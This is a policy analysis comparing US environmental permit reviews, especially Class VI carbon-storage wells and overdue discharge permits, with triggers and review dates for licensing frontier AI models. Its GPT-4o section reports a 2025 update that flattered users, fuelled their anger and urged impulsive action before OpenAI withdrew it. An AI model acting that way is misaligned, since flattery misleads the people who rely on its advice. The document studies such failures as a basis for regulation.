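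Once EPA has approved a plan, the company is legally required to carry it out, even if the permit does not mention that duty. EPA's *Administrative Order on Consent* (2024), issued after fluid leaked through a monitoring well at Decatur, applies this requirement literally. ADM said that another well was giving it adequate data, but EPA treated the missing tests as violations because the plan named the well where ADM had to carry them out.

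This arrangement produces conditions far more specific than any national rule could contain, and the company, which knows the site best, drafts most of them. It also gives the company a reason to promise only what it can easily deliver, so the conditions are only as demanding as the regulator's reviewers can make them. The FRONTIER Act would similarly bind a large AI developer to a safety framework it wrote itself, but no official would have to approve the framework before it took effect.

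### What reopens the permit

A Class VI permit has no fixed expiry date. It lasts for the well's operating life and the aftercare period that follows, which is 50 years unless the operator can justify a different length. ADM's plan for its second well uses ten years, according to EPA's *Post-Injection Site Care and Site Closure Plan* (2017). By contrast, permits for Class I wells, another of EPA's six categories, last at most ten years. Because a Class VI operator never has to reapply, re-examination depends on reviews during the permit's life.

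The operator carries out the technical review. At least every five years, it must recalculate the area of review by the same method as before, and find and repair any wells in the new area that could leak. It must then either submit an amended plan or use monitoring data and modelling to show the authority that no amendment is needed. If the plan changes, the authority has to approve the new version and write it into the permit.

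Under its Decatur plan, ADM begins a recalculation by comparing its measurements with the existing model. If they agree, it reports this and keeps the old boundary. It corrects the model and draws a new boundary only if the carbon dioxide or the pressure may have spread further than predicted.

The recalculation must also happen early if "monitoring and operational conditions warrant", and each operator's plan must define those conditions in advance. ADM's plan for the second well lists eight. They include an unexpected change in pressure or temperature to more than three standard deviations from the average, which would rarely occur by chance, and pressure above 90% of what would crack the rock. They also include signs of carbon dioxide above the confining zone, a change in pressure that suggests a leak in the well, and seismic evidence of a fault.

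ADM's *CCS3 Application* (2022), for a third Decatur well, also lists events that lead only to a discussion. After an earthquake above magnitude 3.5 within eight miles, a breach of a permit condition or a significant change in the site data, ADM and the regulator will decide together whether a recalculation is necessary. This is a sensible way to handle events whose meaning is unclear, though it leaves room for them to agree that an event was insignificant.

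After a new area of review is set, the operator has a year to update its monitoring plan or show that the old one is still adequate. Its emergency plan and financial guarantee must also cover the new area. The guarantee, which may be a bond, an insurance policy or a trust fund, pays for repairs, closure and aftercare if the company cannot. If an amended plan raises the expected cost, the operator has 60 days from the authority's approval of the plan to revise its estimate. If the guarantee is then too small, the operator has 60 days from the cost increase to enlarge it. For the third Decatur well, ADM estimated a total cost of $14.3 million. It set aside nothing for repairing old wells because it knew of none deep enough to leak.

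The authority must also conduct its own review, on a separate schedule from the operator's. *Duration of permits* (eCFR, 1983), which EPA amended in 2010 to cover Class VI, requires the authority to review each permit at least every five years and then decide whether to modify it, revoke and reissue it, terminate it or leave it unchanged. EPA (2026) repeated this duty in the Marquis permit. The regulation does not specify what evidence the authority must consider or require it to publish its conclusion, whereas the operator's review has a prescribed method and a list of required submissions.

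States with primacy may set stricter terms. Wyoming's rules (*020-24 Wyo. Code R. § 24-8*) require operators to recalculate the area of review at least every two years during injection and at least every five years afterwards. More reviews will fall to the states as primacy spreads. Hasan's *From Federal Permitting to Primacy* reports that Texas received primacy in November 2025.

### An invented example

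Suppose EPA issues a permit in January 2027 and the operator starts injecting a year later. The operator's model shows an area of review of 30 square miles, with no old wells deep enough to pose a leakage risk, and predicts that the plume will reach a monitoring well two miles to the east in 2034. A routine survey finds carbon dioxide there in June 2030. The operator's plan lists early arrival at a monitoring well as a trigger, so the operator must recalculate the area of review before the scheduled date of January 2033.

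| Date | Who acts | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 2030 | Operator | Finds carbon dioxide four years early and starts a recalculation | None in the rule |
| July 2030 | Operator | Includes the finding in its regular report to EPA | Every six months |
| 2 December 2030 | Operator | Finishes the new model. The area grows to 42 square miles and now includes a 1950s oil well with no record of plugging | None in the rule |
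| 3 December 2030 | Operator | Pauses injection and tells EPA that the plume could endanger drinking water | 24 hours for the report |
| 1 March 2031 | Operator | Submits an amended area of review plan, with a schedule for plugging the oil well, and an emergency plan to match | None in the rule; ADM's plan allows a year for its report |
| 1 October 2031 | EPA | Approves the plan after public comment and modifies the permit | None |
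| 30 November 2031 | Operator | Adds the cost of plugging the oil well to its estimate | 60 days after approval |
| 2 December 2031 | Operator | Submits an amended monitoring plan, with a new monitoring well near the oil well | One year after the recalculation |
| January 2032 | EPA | Completes its own review of the whole permit | Five years after the permit was issued |
| 29 January 2032 | Operator | Increases its bond to cover the new estimate | 60 days after the estimate rises |

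The trigger brings the recalculation forward by more than two years, so the operator learns about the oil well before the plume reaches it. The system should work this way, but its strict deadlines apply mostly to reports and paperwork. An operator that attributes the June survey result to measurement error could lose a year before starting work, and EPA has no deadline for approving the plan. There is usually time to spare when a plume moves a few hundred yards a year.

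Much also depends on how well the operator wrote its triggers. If it had listed only pressure and temperature, the early arrival of the plume might not have counted as a trigger, and a new calculation would have depended on whether somebody at the company or EPA thought that conditions "warranted" it.

### How many reviews anyone has completed

The public record appears to contain no completed five-year recalculations. As of June 2024, only two Class VI wells permitted by EPA had been built and were able to operate, both ADM's at Decatur. EPA received eight applications from 2010 through 2020. The inspector general's count excludes wells permitted by states with primacy.

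Only the second of the two wells can show much about reviews during injection, because ADM stopped injecting into the first in November 2014, before EPA issued that well's Class VI permit. The second well's permit took effect in April 2017, so a recalculation on the five-year cycle was due in about 2022, as was EPA's own review.

EPA did amend the second well's permit in December 2021, but the amended permit's area of review plan still relied on modelling that ADM had finished before injection began and on a count of nearby wells from April 2016. The plan used the same simulation software as the version from before the well opened, EPA's *Area of Review and Corrective Action Plan* (2016). If officials treated the amendment as their five-year review, they left the central prediction unchanged.

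A recalculation in 2022 would have had plenty of new data to use. The model assumed that ADM would inject a million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year for five years, but ADM's *Class VI Semi-Annual Report* (2023) puts the actual total at 2.95 million tonnes by the end of 2022, after nearly six years. Less carbon dioxide should mean a smaller plume, but the official map was still based on an injection programme that had not happened. The pressure in the well differed from the model's forecast by 6.9%, which ADM attributed to clogging where the carbon dioxide enters the rock. ADM reported no sign of movement out of the storage zone.

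The report also shows how a trigger can stop working without anyone changing it. One gauge at the second monitoring well measured pressure in the rock just above the confining zone, where a leak would show up first. It essentially failed in July 2021 and was returning about 1% of the expected readings, so a trigger that depends on an unexpected pressure reading could not work there. ADM said it was relying on the other deep monitoring well instead.

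ADM may have sent EPA a recalculation that neither published, but an outsider cannot learn from Decatur what a scheduled review costs, how long it takes or how often it changes the boundary. The nearest equivalent came after the leak, when EPA ordered ADM to map the escaped fluid by a method modelled on the area of review. ADM (2025) reported that it had submitted the assessment by September 2025, and ADM (2026) that it had applied that November to modify the permits for both wells. This reassessment had consequences, but it was prompted by an accident and an enforcement order, and it covered only the escaped fluid.

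The evidence on first approvals is better. The changes that EPA and ADM made between construction and injection are the clearest case so far of new data altering a Class VI permit in the way the rule was meant to work. Evidence on the five-year reviews will take longer, since the Marquis permit, for example, is not due for its first review until about 2031.

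## Changes that should reopen an AI licence

Before injecting carbon dioxide underground, a Class VI well operator has to list the conditions that would make it recalculate its area of review early. An authority that licensed AI models would need a similar but longer list, because developers keep altering their models after release, while stored carbon dioxide stays the same substance.

An AI licence could be reopened because of changes to the system, changes around it, or new knowledge about it. A developer plans most changes to its own system, so the authority can require tests before users get them. The authority can only require a quick response to a new hacking technique or the discovery of a flaw, because these aren't planned.

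### Changes to the system

The most obvious reason to reopen a licence is a change to the model's weights. A developer that trains a model further, even to correct one fault, cannot fully predict what else will change. A developer can also make a model more capable without changing its weights, by connecting it to a web browser or a program that runs code, or by allowing more computation per answer so that it can reason for longer or make several attempts. Loosening a safeguard gives users access to more of the model's existing abilities.

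*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares techniques for improving existing models on a single scale, the "compute-equivalent gain", which is how many times more training computation the original model would have needed to match the improved one. Suppose a model trained with 4 × 10²⁴ operations scores 60% on a mathematics test when it has a calculator, and a model without one would need 2 × 10²⁵ operations to reach the same score. The gain is five. On that test, the model with the calculator performs like one above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, although its developer did almost no extra training.

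"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" surveys techniques for improving a model after its initial training. It measures each technique's gain as the multiple of training computation that would have improved performance by the same amount. Most of the techniques had a gain above five, and some above 20, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a calendar, beat GPT-3 on several tests, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much computation in training. Prompting a model to reason step by step gave a gain above nine on many tests. It required no training but used about ten times as much computation per answer.

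Davidson and colleagues worked from published results, ran no experiments and had little confidence in any single estimate. The gains are also limited to certain tasks. A calculator, for example, does not help a model write a better essay. Developers now build step-by-step reasoning and tool use into frontier models before release, so the 2023 techniques would add less today.

Later experiments found that models' hacking skills could still be improved cheaply. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) reports that fine-tuning an open model with 14 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) raised the share of hacking puzzles it solved at the first attempt from 2.0% to 7.7%. A second attempt took the share to 9.6%. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker with very little money. Using one high-end chip for eight hours, they raised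 an agent's score on another set of puzzles by more than 40% from its starting level. They point out that hacking suits repeated improvement because the attacker can check whether an attempt worked. Gains may come more slowly in biology, where checking takes a laboratory.

It is less clear how far extra computation alone can improve a model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that somebody could use 100,000 times the usual computation on a few important tasks to lift a model from below a legal training threshold to the level of models above it. It also notes that performance tends to plateau, and that a GPT-4-generation model could probably not use most of that computation well. But *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds that a little further training can teach a model to use longer reasoning, with large gains. A trigger that considered fine-tuning and computation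 separately could miss their combined effect.

Companies' own rules do not reliably allow for these changes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades the safety policies that developers publish, gave the Abu Dhabi company G42 half marks for how often it retests its models and zero for explaining how its tests allow for later improvements.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

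In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that combined several changes, including a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI thought that together they had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check.

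OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it, but some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off. The company had no release test for flattery, and the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. It relied on the automated tests and the user trial, and finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the new version flattered users too much. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

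If GPT-4o's licence had required a review whenever the weights changed, the update would have led to one, but the authority would have received good test results. The useful evidence was the testers' unease, which a form with space only for scores would probably have left out. A licence that relied on the developer to judge which changes were important would not have led to a review, because OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. OpenAI has since concluded that there is no such thing as a "small" launch. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) he was concerned that the company had deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones it wanted.

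OpenAI found and reversed the fault in about four days, faster than any licensing authority is likely to manage. It could do so only because it hosts the model on its own computers.

### Changes around the system

A model can become more dangerous even if its developer doesn't change it, and the simplest way is for it to gain more users. A fault that harms one user in a million each week harms ten people a week when the model has ten million users, and 500 when it has 500 million.

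New uses are harder to count. OpenAI said people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which was less common even a year earlier. Flattery that annoys a programmer can harm someone deciding whether to stop taking medication. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) say in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, because what a frontier model can do depends on the context, prompt, tools and other software around it. They add that most organisations do not list possible misuses systematically.

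One option is to license each use separately. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a certificate that covers one model in one use, with specified data, permitted actions, human supervision and shutdown controls. The authority could suspend or revoke it after a serious incident, a drift in the model's behaviour or a change in the rules. This could work for a hospital's diagnostic tool, but a general-purpose model with hundreds of millions of users would need more certificates than anyone could issue. Its licence would have to name a few kinds of use, such as medical advice or control of industrial equipment, whose growth would reopen the licence.

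New attack methods weaken safeguards that reviewers had relied on. A trick for getting round a model's refusals can spread online within a day. If the developer has published the weights, outsiders can also fine-tune the model, and the developer may never find out. The authority could have examined such a change in advance if the developer hosted the model, but with published weights it learns about the change afterwards, if at all.

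Changes in other models can also be a reason to reopen a licence. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that modern AI systems rarely consist of one model working alone. Reviewers might approve a model partly because it is bad at operating a computer, and a year later a customer might pair it with another model that is good at it. The authority might also reasonably relax a restriction on the licensed model if anyone can download a rival that gives the same dangerous help, because the restriction would then protect fewer people.

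### New knowledge

Sometimes only the evidence changes. A researcher may find that a model released a year ago can plan a cyberattack if the prompt is in a different form, or a better test may reveal an ability that the old one could not detect. The model already had these abilities when the authority approved it.

Test results can also lose their value. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes that test makers list in advance the events that call for reconsidering a test. Examples are saturation, where models score so highly that the test no longer separates them, and contamination, where the questions have leaked into training data. An authority that had based a licence on a test would want to know when either had happened.

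*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports on a workshop about models that estimate the risk from AI. The participants did not agree on how often to update these estimates, but most thought that changes in the evidence should prompt an update and that a fixed calendar alone was not enough. Their examples were the release of a much more capable model, a new kind of attack, a new test result and the failure of a core assumption.

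Another idea from the workshop is to record every assumption with its evidence and a level of confidence. For example, a licence file might include the assumption that an expert needs a week to get past the model's biology filter, held with medium confidence and based on one outside test. If somebody then publishes a method that takes an hour, the authority knows which part of the file to reopen.

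*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that a changed prompt, a new type of request or a shift in observed failures should reopen only the evidence it affects. Evaluators can often reuse task definitions and scoring rules, but they need new evidence about the model's answers once the model has changed materially. The paper recommends scaling the retesting to the stakes and to how opaque the change is. Without such limits, retesting for a long list of triggers would be too expensive.

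### Legal tests of "changed enough"

Under the EU's AI Act, the supplier of a "high-risk" system, such as software that screens job applicants, must repeat its assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the supplier did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. This test works best for a tool with a single use, since it is hard to say when the purpose of a general-purpose model has changed.

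Different rules apply to general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not binding, treat a model as the same model throughout any changes its own developer makes after the main training run begins, so no such update creates a new model. The developer of a model with systemic risk must instead assess the risks continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions.

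If a different company modifies the model, it takes on a developer's legal duties only when the change significantly alters the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that trained the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate that amount, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ operations. The Commission prefers to measure computation because companies can estimate it fairly easily. The Commission expects a change of that size to alter the risk in ways that the original developer could not have foreseen.

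The European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges that the threshold is high and that most fine-tuning falls below it. Among the techniques whose computation Davidson and colleagues estimated in their survey, the most demanding used about 10% of the original training computation and most used less than 1%, so none would have reached the threshold of a third. The threshold may be reasonable for its purpose of deciding when a small company should carry the same duties as OpenAI, but as a trigger for re-examining a licence, it would miss nearly every improvement that researchers have measured.

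Another rule in the same guidelines is closer to what a licence needs. A developer whose model exceeds 10²⁵ operations can try to persuade the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk. If it succeeds, it must notify the Commission again when any of the facts behind that decision changes substantially, and the Commission can reverse the decision. This trigger depends on the reasons for the permission, so even a tiny change counts if it undermines one of them.

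#### Approving updates in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers get approval for future updates along with the device. Congress wrote this into law in December 2022. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan that describes each planned modification, sets out the data, tests and pass marks the manufacturer will use, and weighs the benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without applying again.

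The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) uses hypothetical cases to show the limits of such plans. In one, intensive care software sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and the plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms. The manufacturer can release the retrained version if it passes the agreed tests. In a variation, the retrained software can also predict instability before it starts. The manufacturer wants to advertise this ability, which the plan does not mention, so it must apply again.

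In a second case, the plan for software that examines photographs of skin lesions lets the manufacturer add new smartphones if their cameras meet a stated specification. It does not allow heat-sensing cameras or a version for patients to use without a doctor. A manufacturer also has to apply again if it makes a planned update to its ventilator software but checks it against a different reference standard from the one in the plan. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts (FDA, 2025).

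If an AI licence included a plan for changes approved in advance, the developer and the authority could settle the pass marks once, before there is pressure to release a model. But the FDA wants such plans to list a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and a frontier developer often does not know what its next round of training will produce. A plan for a frontier model would have to limit results, for example by allowing any retraining that keeps the model's scores on agreed tests of dangerous abilities below a fixed level.

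### Three updates and who decides

Suppose an authority has licensed a model that its developer hosts, with a plan containing these rules:

- The developer may strengthen a safeguard at once and must report the change within a week. Weakening one needs approval.
- It may add tools that only read information, such as web search. A tool that lets the model take a new kind of action needs approval.
- It may raise the computation per answer to eight times the level at release, because the original tests covered that much.
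- It must rerun the agreed tests on any new weights, and an outside evaluator must confirm the results before release.
- It must report any newly found way round a safeguard, and the authority then reassesses that safeguard.

| Update | Trigger | Who decides | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety patch: a filter that blocks a new way of getting help with pathogens | The discovery of the flaw, not the patch | The developer releases the patch; the authority decides whether more is necessary | The patch goes live the same day, and the authority reopens the evidence on that safeguard |
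| Tool connection: the model can place orders with laboratory suppliers | A new kind of action | The authority | Users wait while evaluators test the model with the tool |
| Doubled computation budget | None, because the original tests covered it | The developer | The developer records the change; a fourth doubling would pass the limit |

The safety patch is a simple case only because it is a separate filter. If the developer fixed the flaw by retraining the model, the rule on new weights would apply, and after GPT-4o it is hard to argue that well-meant retraining needs no check. An authority might let the developer release an urgent fix first and have the evaluator test it within days.

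The tool connection uses no training computation, so a test like the EU's one-third threshold would score it at zero. The connection is also harder to control if a customer makes it. The developer would then need to forbid such connections in its terms or detect them in use.

Whether the doubled budget should reopen the licence depends on whether the system was already tested at budgets above those the developer planned to sell. Davidson and colleagues suggest a similar "safety buffer", in which protective measures start below the level of ability considered dangerous. A larger buffer means the licence has to reopen less often, but testing at eight times the normal budget costs more, and a developer will want to know why eight was the right number.

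Under the EU's current code of practice, the developer would make all three decisions itself.

### Too many triggers or too few

If every change reopened the licence, the authority would have to examine each edit to the model's standing instructions. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o within a year, and each combined many smaller adjustments. At Decatur, EPA took about five months to put one proposed permit modification into effect. If OpenAI had needed an approval that slow for its Sunday night correction, the flattering version would have stayed in use until the autumn. Developers would also have a reason to save up changes and submit them together, which would make it harder to tell which one caused a problem.

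When a trigger is too narrow, the failure is harder to notice. Suppose a licence reopens only if an update raises the model's score on a hacking test by more than 10% over the previous version, and the developer releases ten updates that each raise it by 4%. No update reopens the licence, but the final score is 48% higher than the one the authority approved. If the authority compared each update with the approved version instead, the third would reopen the licence because the score would be 12.5% higher.

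Medical devices have drifted in this way because manufacturers can get US clearance by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to an older one. Ong and colleagues report that close to two-thirds of AI-based software devices took that route, some by comparison with devices that used no machine learning. Under the change control law, manufacturers must compare a new device with the version of the older one that the FDA reviewed, without any updates later made under a change control plan. They can use an updated version for comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

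Comparing a system with its approved version does not detect gradual changes that the developer doesn't cause, such as steady growth in users or slow improvement in attackers' methods. Each step may be too small for anyone to have listed it as a trigger, so the licence also needs a review date.

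## Review dates, expiry dates and overdue renewals

A review date catches slow changes only if the authority keeps to it, and US environmental agencies often miss theirs. Their permits set the date in different ways. A Class VI permit has no expiry date, only a review at least every five years. Permits to discharge wastewater into rivers and lakes last no more than five years, according to EPA's *NPDES Program Management and Oversight*. (NPDES is the National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System, under which EPA and the states issue these permits.)

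A hazardous waste permit lasts ten years at most. For sites that dispose of waste on land, such as landfills, the federal rule also requires a review after five years, and the authority must then modify the permit as necessary (reproduced in J. J. Keller, 2023). Large air polluters hold Title V permits, named after part of the Clean Air Act, which generally cannot last more than five years (Szabo, 2026, *Guidance on Streamlining Clean Air Act Title V Operating Permit Renewals*).

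| Permit | Longest term | Scheduled re-examination | If the authority is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class VI carbon storage | Life of the site, plus aftercare | Review at least every five years | Permit continues |
| Water discharge | Five years | Renewal | Old permit continues if the holder applied 180 days before expiry |
| Hazardous waste | Ten years | Renewal, plus a review after five years for land disposal | Old permit continues if the holder sent a complete application in time |
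| Air (Title V) | Generally five years | Renewal | Old permit continues if the holder applied six months before expiry |

A renewal produces a new permit, which the authority normally has to publish in draft for comment. A Class VI review can end without a published decision, so outsiders can count late renewals much more easily than late reviews.

### How an expired permit stays in force

Suppose a paper mill's discharge permit runs from 1 July 2020 to 30 June 2025. The mill must send the state a complete application for a new permit by 1 January 2025, at least 180 days before the old one expires. If it does this and the state has not decided by 30 June, administrative continuance keeps the old permit in force with the same limits until the state acts. EPA does not count the permit as backlogged until 27 December 2025, 180 days after expiry and almost a year after the application deadline.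 If the mill misses the January deadline, it loses administrative continuance and may have to stop discharging on 30 June.

The permit therefore ends on its expiry date only if the holder fails to apply for renewal. This is reasonable, because otherwise a slow office could shut down a town's sewage works when the town had done nothing wrong. But continuance also gives the holder and the state, the two parties that could end a delay, little reason to do so. The mill keeps its permit and the state avoids an argument about new limits, while people who fish downstream may not know that the renewal is late. The next five-year term starts only when the state issues the new permit, so a permit renewed ten years late gets a full re-examination once in 15 years.

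### How many permits are overdue

States had issued 42,608 of the individual discharge permits in use on 1 October 2024, and 9,369 of those (22.0%) were backlogged, according to EPA's *FY 2024 End of Year NPDES Individual State-Issued Existing Permit Backlog* (2024). Of the 764 permits that EPA had issued itself, 252 (33.0%) were backlogged on the same date (EPA, 2024). North Dakota had no backlogged permits and Indiana had 10 out of 1,132, but Wisconsin had 982 out of 1,217.

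Many smaller sites share a general permit, which covers a whole category of dischargers, so one late renewal can leave thousands of sites on old terms. EPA's *FY 2025 End of Year NPDES State-Issued General Permit Covered Facility Backlog* (2025) reports that 47,467 facilities, or 27.0% of those counted, depended on a backlogged state general permit on 1 October 2025. California accounted for 19,728 of them, under 16 permits. For general permits that EPA issues, the share was 3.2% (EPA, 2025), largely because a single up-to-date permit covered 10,493 of the 17,357 facilities.

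Since 1999, EPA has set goals for keeping 90% of discharge permits current. It originally counted a permit as backlogged as soon as it expired, but now waits 180 days. Even under the looser definition, only 78% of the individual permits issued by states were current in October 2024. The agency's inspector general had already reported "varying success" in *Efforts to Manage Backlog of Water Discharge Permits* (2005).

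Oregon counts every permit that has passed its expiry date. The state Department of Environmental Quality's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) lists only 137 of 310 individual permits as current on 3 December 2025. Another 46 had been running on continuance for at least 15 years. The oldest, for a metals plant in Albany, expired in 1993.

The department has cut its backlog by more than 30% since 2020, but it will not clear the rest at its current pace. With 310 permits that each last five years, it needs to renew 62 a year to keep them all current. In the year to September 2025 it completed 27 renewals, counting three terminations. At that rate only about 135 permits can be current, which is almost exactly the number of current permits Oregon has now.

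Figures for other permits are less complete. EPA's *Title V Permitting Statistics Inventory* states that the agency collects national data on how promptly states issue Title V air permits but does not publish them. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, 28 industrial sites needed such permits in 2024. TribLive's *Delayed air quality permits from state, Allegheny County raise concerns about pollution* reported that the county was more than a decade late in renewing a steel-processing plant's permit and more than two years late in renewing a gas power station's. No comparable national count of late hazardous waste renewals appears to be public.

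A determined agency can clear a backlog of overdue permits. Pennsylvania Business Report's *Permitting backlog quashed by state Department of Environmental Protection* (2025) says the state had processed all 2,402 permits that were overdue in November 2023. However, that total covers many kinds of permit, and some air permits were still late at the time of TribLive's report.

Reviews can fall behind even when a licence has no expiry date. EPA must review every registered pesticide at least once every 15 years, and 799 reviews were due by the end of September 2026. According to a report summarised in National Law Review, the agency was behind schedule and the backlog was delaying the reassessment of older products. In the year to September 2025, EPA completed four final decisions on conventional pesticides. EPA's *FY 2027 Performance Goals* (2026) nevertheless shows a score of 100% for these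 reviews, because the measure is the share of completed decisions that met every legal requirement, however few were completed.

### What the delays did to pollution limits

Oregon DEQ acknowledges that permits that run past their expiry date may not reflect newer water standards or newer caps on the total pollution a river can take. A 2018 state audit of Oregon's air permits, quoted in Rogue Valley Times' *Oregon needs to reduce air quality permit backlog* (2024), found that without a renewal, businesses might not give the regulator data showing that they were complying with new or updated rules. According to the audit, late permits and a backlog of inspections together endangered the state's air quality.

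Oregon's legislature then raised the fees that pay for the programme, for the first time in nearly 13 years. Oregon DEQ (2025) told legislators that it could not make significant headway on the backlog because the increases came in stages. In Allegheny County, the controller's review of 2024 found the air permit backlog to be a repeat concern, according to *Allegheny Co. Controller Issues Annual Review of Title V Program* (2025) by GASP, a local clean-air group.

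These findings cover outdated limits and missing data, but they don't measure extra pollution. That would be hard to estimate because nobody knows what limits a timely renewal would have set. A spokesman for Pennsylvania's environment department told TribLive that polluters must still obey their existing permits and that inspectors visit regularly. An expired permit may do no harm if the standards haven't changed, but a late renewal can keep the regulator from finding out whether the standards need to change.

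In April 2026 EPA tried to speed up air permit renewals by asking less of companies and states. Under Szabo's guidance, if neither the permit's terms nor the underlying rules have changed, a state may let the company essentially resubmit its last application with a new date. The state can still ask for more information, but it need not justify the unchanged terms again unless public comments raise significant challenges to them. EPA (2026) presented this as a way to reduce backlogs. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *EPA Issues Guidance on Streamlining Clean Air Act Title V Permit Renewals*, thinks the guidance discourages states from re-examining old decisions.

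This is defensible for air permits, because a Title V permit mainly gathers limits that other rules have already set. An AI licence would rest on evidence about the model itself, and that evidence can go out of date even if the developer changes nothing and the law stays the same. A developer that resubmitted last year's test results with a new date would meet the renewal deadline without giving the authority anything new to examine.

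### How quickly the evidence ages

METR, a research group that tests AI models, tracks the length of software task that models can complete about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In November 2026 METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would grow about 10-fold in 12 months, 100-fold in 24 months and 100,000-fold in five years.

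The age of the evidence behind a licence depends on how long each review takes as well as the gap between reviews. Suppose an authority starts a review every January and decides each June. Its June 2027 decision relies on tests from January 2027 and stays in force until the next decision in June 2028. By then the tests are 17 months old, because the five months of review add to the 12 months between decisions.

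The table applies this to four schedules. The last column uses a slower pace of threefold a year. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives this as the approximate rate before 2024.

| Review starts | Time to decide | Oldest evidence in use | Growth in task length at METR's pace | Growth at threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every five years, as for a Class VI permit | 12 months | 72 months | About 1,000,000-fold | About 730-fold |
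| Every year | 6 months | 18 months | 32-fold | 5-fold |
| Every six months | 3 months | 9 months | Nearly 6-fold | 2.3-fold |
| Every three months | 1 month | 4 months | 2.2-fold | 1.4-fold |

Delays matter as much as the schedule. If the yearly review finished a year late, its evidence would be 30 months old and the growth would be more than 300-fold. The shortest schedule would also require the authority to spend four months of every year reviewing each model.

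The five-year figure is useful only as a warning against copying the Class VI interval. METR's best result in November was a task of about 27 hours, and multiplying that by 100,000 gives a job that would take one person more than a thousand working years. The LessWrong post, from earlier in 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once developers were using much of their computing power for reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind many recent gains. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet, but it is weak evidence about 2031.

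Task length does not measure danger either. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises people for sharing METR's results as a sign that AI will soon replace much of the workforce, when the benchmark measures software engineering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* warns that progress may have been slower where answers are harder to check, as they are in most laboratory biology. According to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026), most of the tasks behind its original measure took people eight hours or less, so METR has had to build longer ones.

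*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* raises the more basic objection that a benchmark can show that one model is better than another, but not how many times better. A 10-fold rise in task length therefore need not mean 10 times the ability, let alone 10 times the risk. This can also make a stale review more dangerous than the table suggests because, as the essay notes, a small rise in score could be a large rise in ability. For a task like designing a pathogen, the change that matters is from never succeeding to succeeding occasionally.

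A licensed model doesn't get better at long tasks if its developer doesn't change it. The growth in this ability is in the newest models, which may include ones that attackers use or that a customer connects to the licensed system. If the developer keeps updating the licensed model under the same licence, its abilities may grow at a similar pace unless a trigger reopens the licence first.

On these numbers, a general-purpose frontier model needs a review at least every six months, with a decision within about three months. The EU code also sets a six-month interval for developers' own reports, but it gives officials no deadline. A yearly review might be enough for a less capable model with a narrow use.

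### What happens when a review is late

Since authorities miss deadlines, a law has to specify what happens to the licence in the meantime. The licence can continue unchanged, be restricted to a narrower set of uses, or lapse.

If the licence continues, users can carry on without interruption, including a hospital that has built its record-keeping on the model. A developer that filed its evidence on time is also not penalised for the authority's delay. The safety drawback is that a decision based on old evidence stays in force indefinitely, and the discharge permits are an example of how long that can last.

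Continuance also lets officials leave renewals until last. A company waiting for its first permit complains because it cannot open, while one waiting for a renewal has little reason to. In eight of EPA's ten regions, 192 renewals of EPA-issued discharge permits were backlogged in October 2024, compared with only seven overdue applications for new permits (EPA, 2024). The comparison is rough, because EPA allows a year for a new application and far fewer companies apply for new permits than for renewals. More directly, Oregon attributed eight of the 60 permit postponements it made in 2025 to competing work on new applications, four from data centres and four from hydroelectric plants. An AI authority would face the same pressure to put off renewals every time a developer wanted to launch a model.

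If a licence lapses when its review is overdue, the developer has a strong reason to press for a decision, and nobody can keep using a model because its review was forgotten. A lapse is less drastic for AI than for a sewage works, because developers replace their models every few months and many users could switch if they had notice. A sudden shutdown could still be dangerous for users who could not switch quickly, such as a clinic that had tested its procedures on one version. A lapse would also punish the developer for the authority's slowness.

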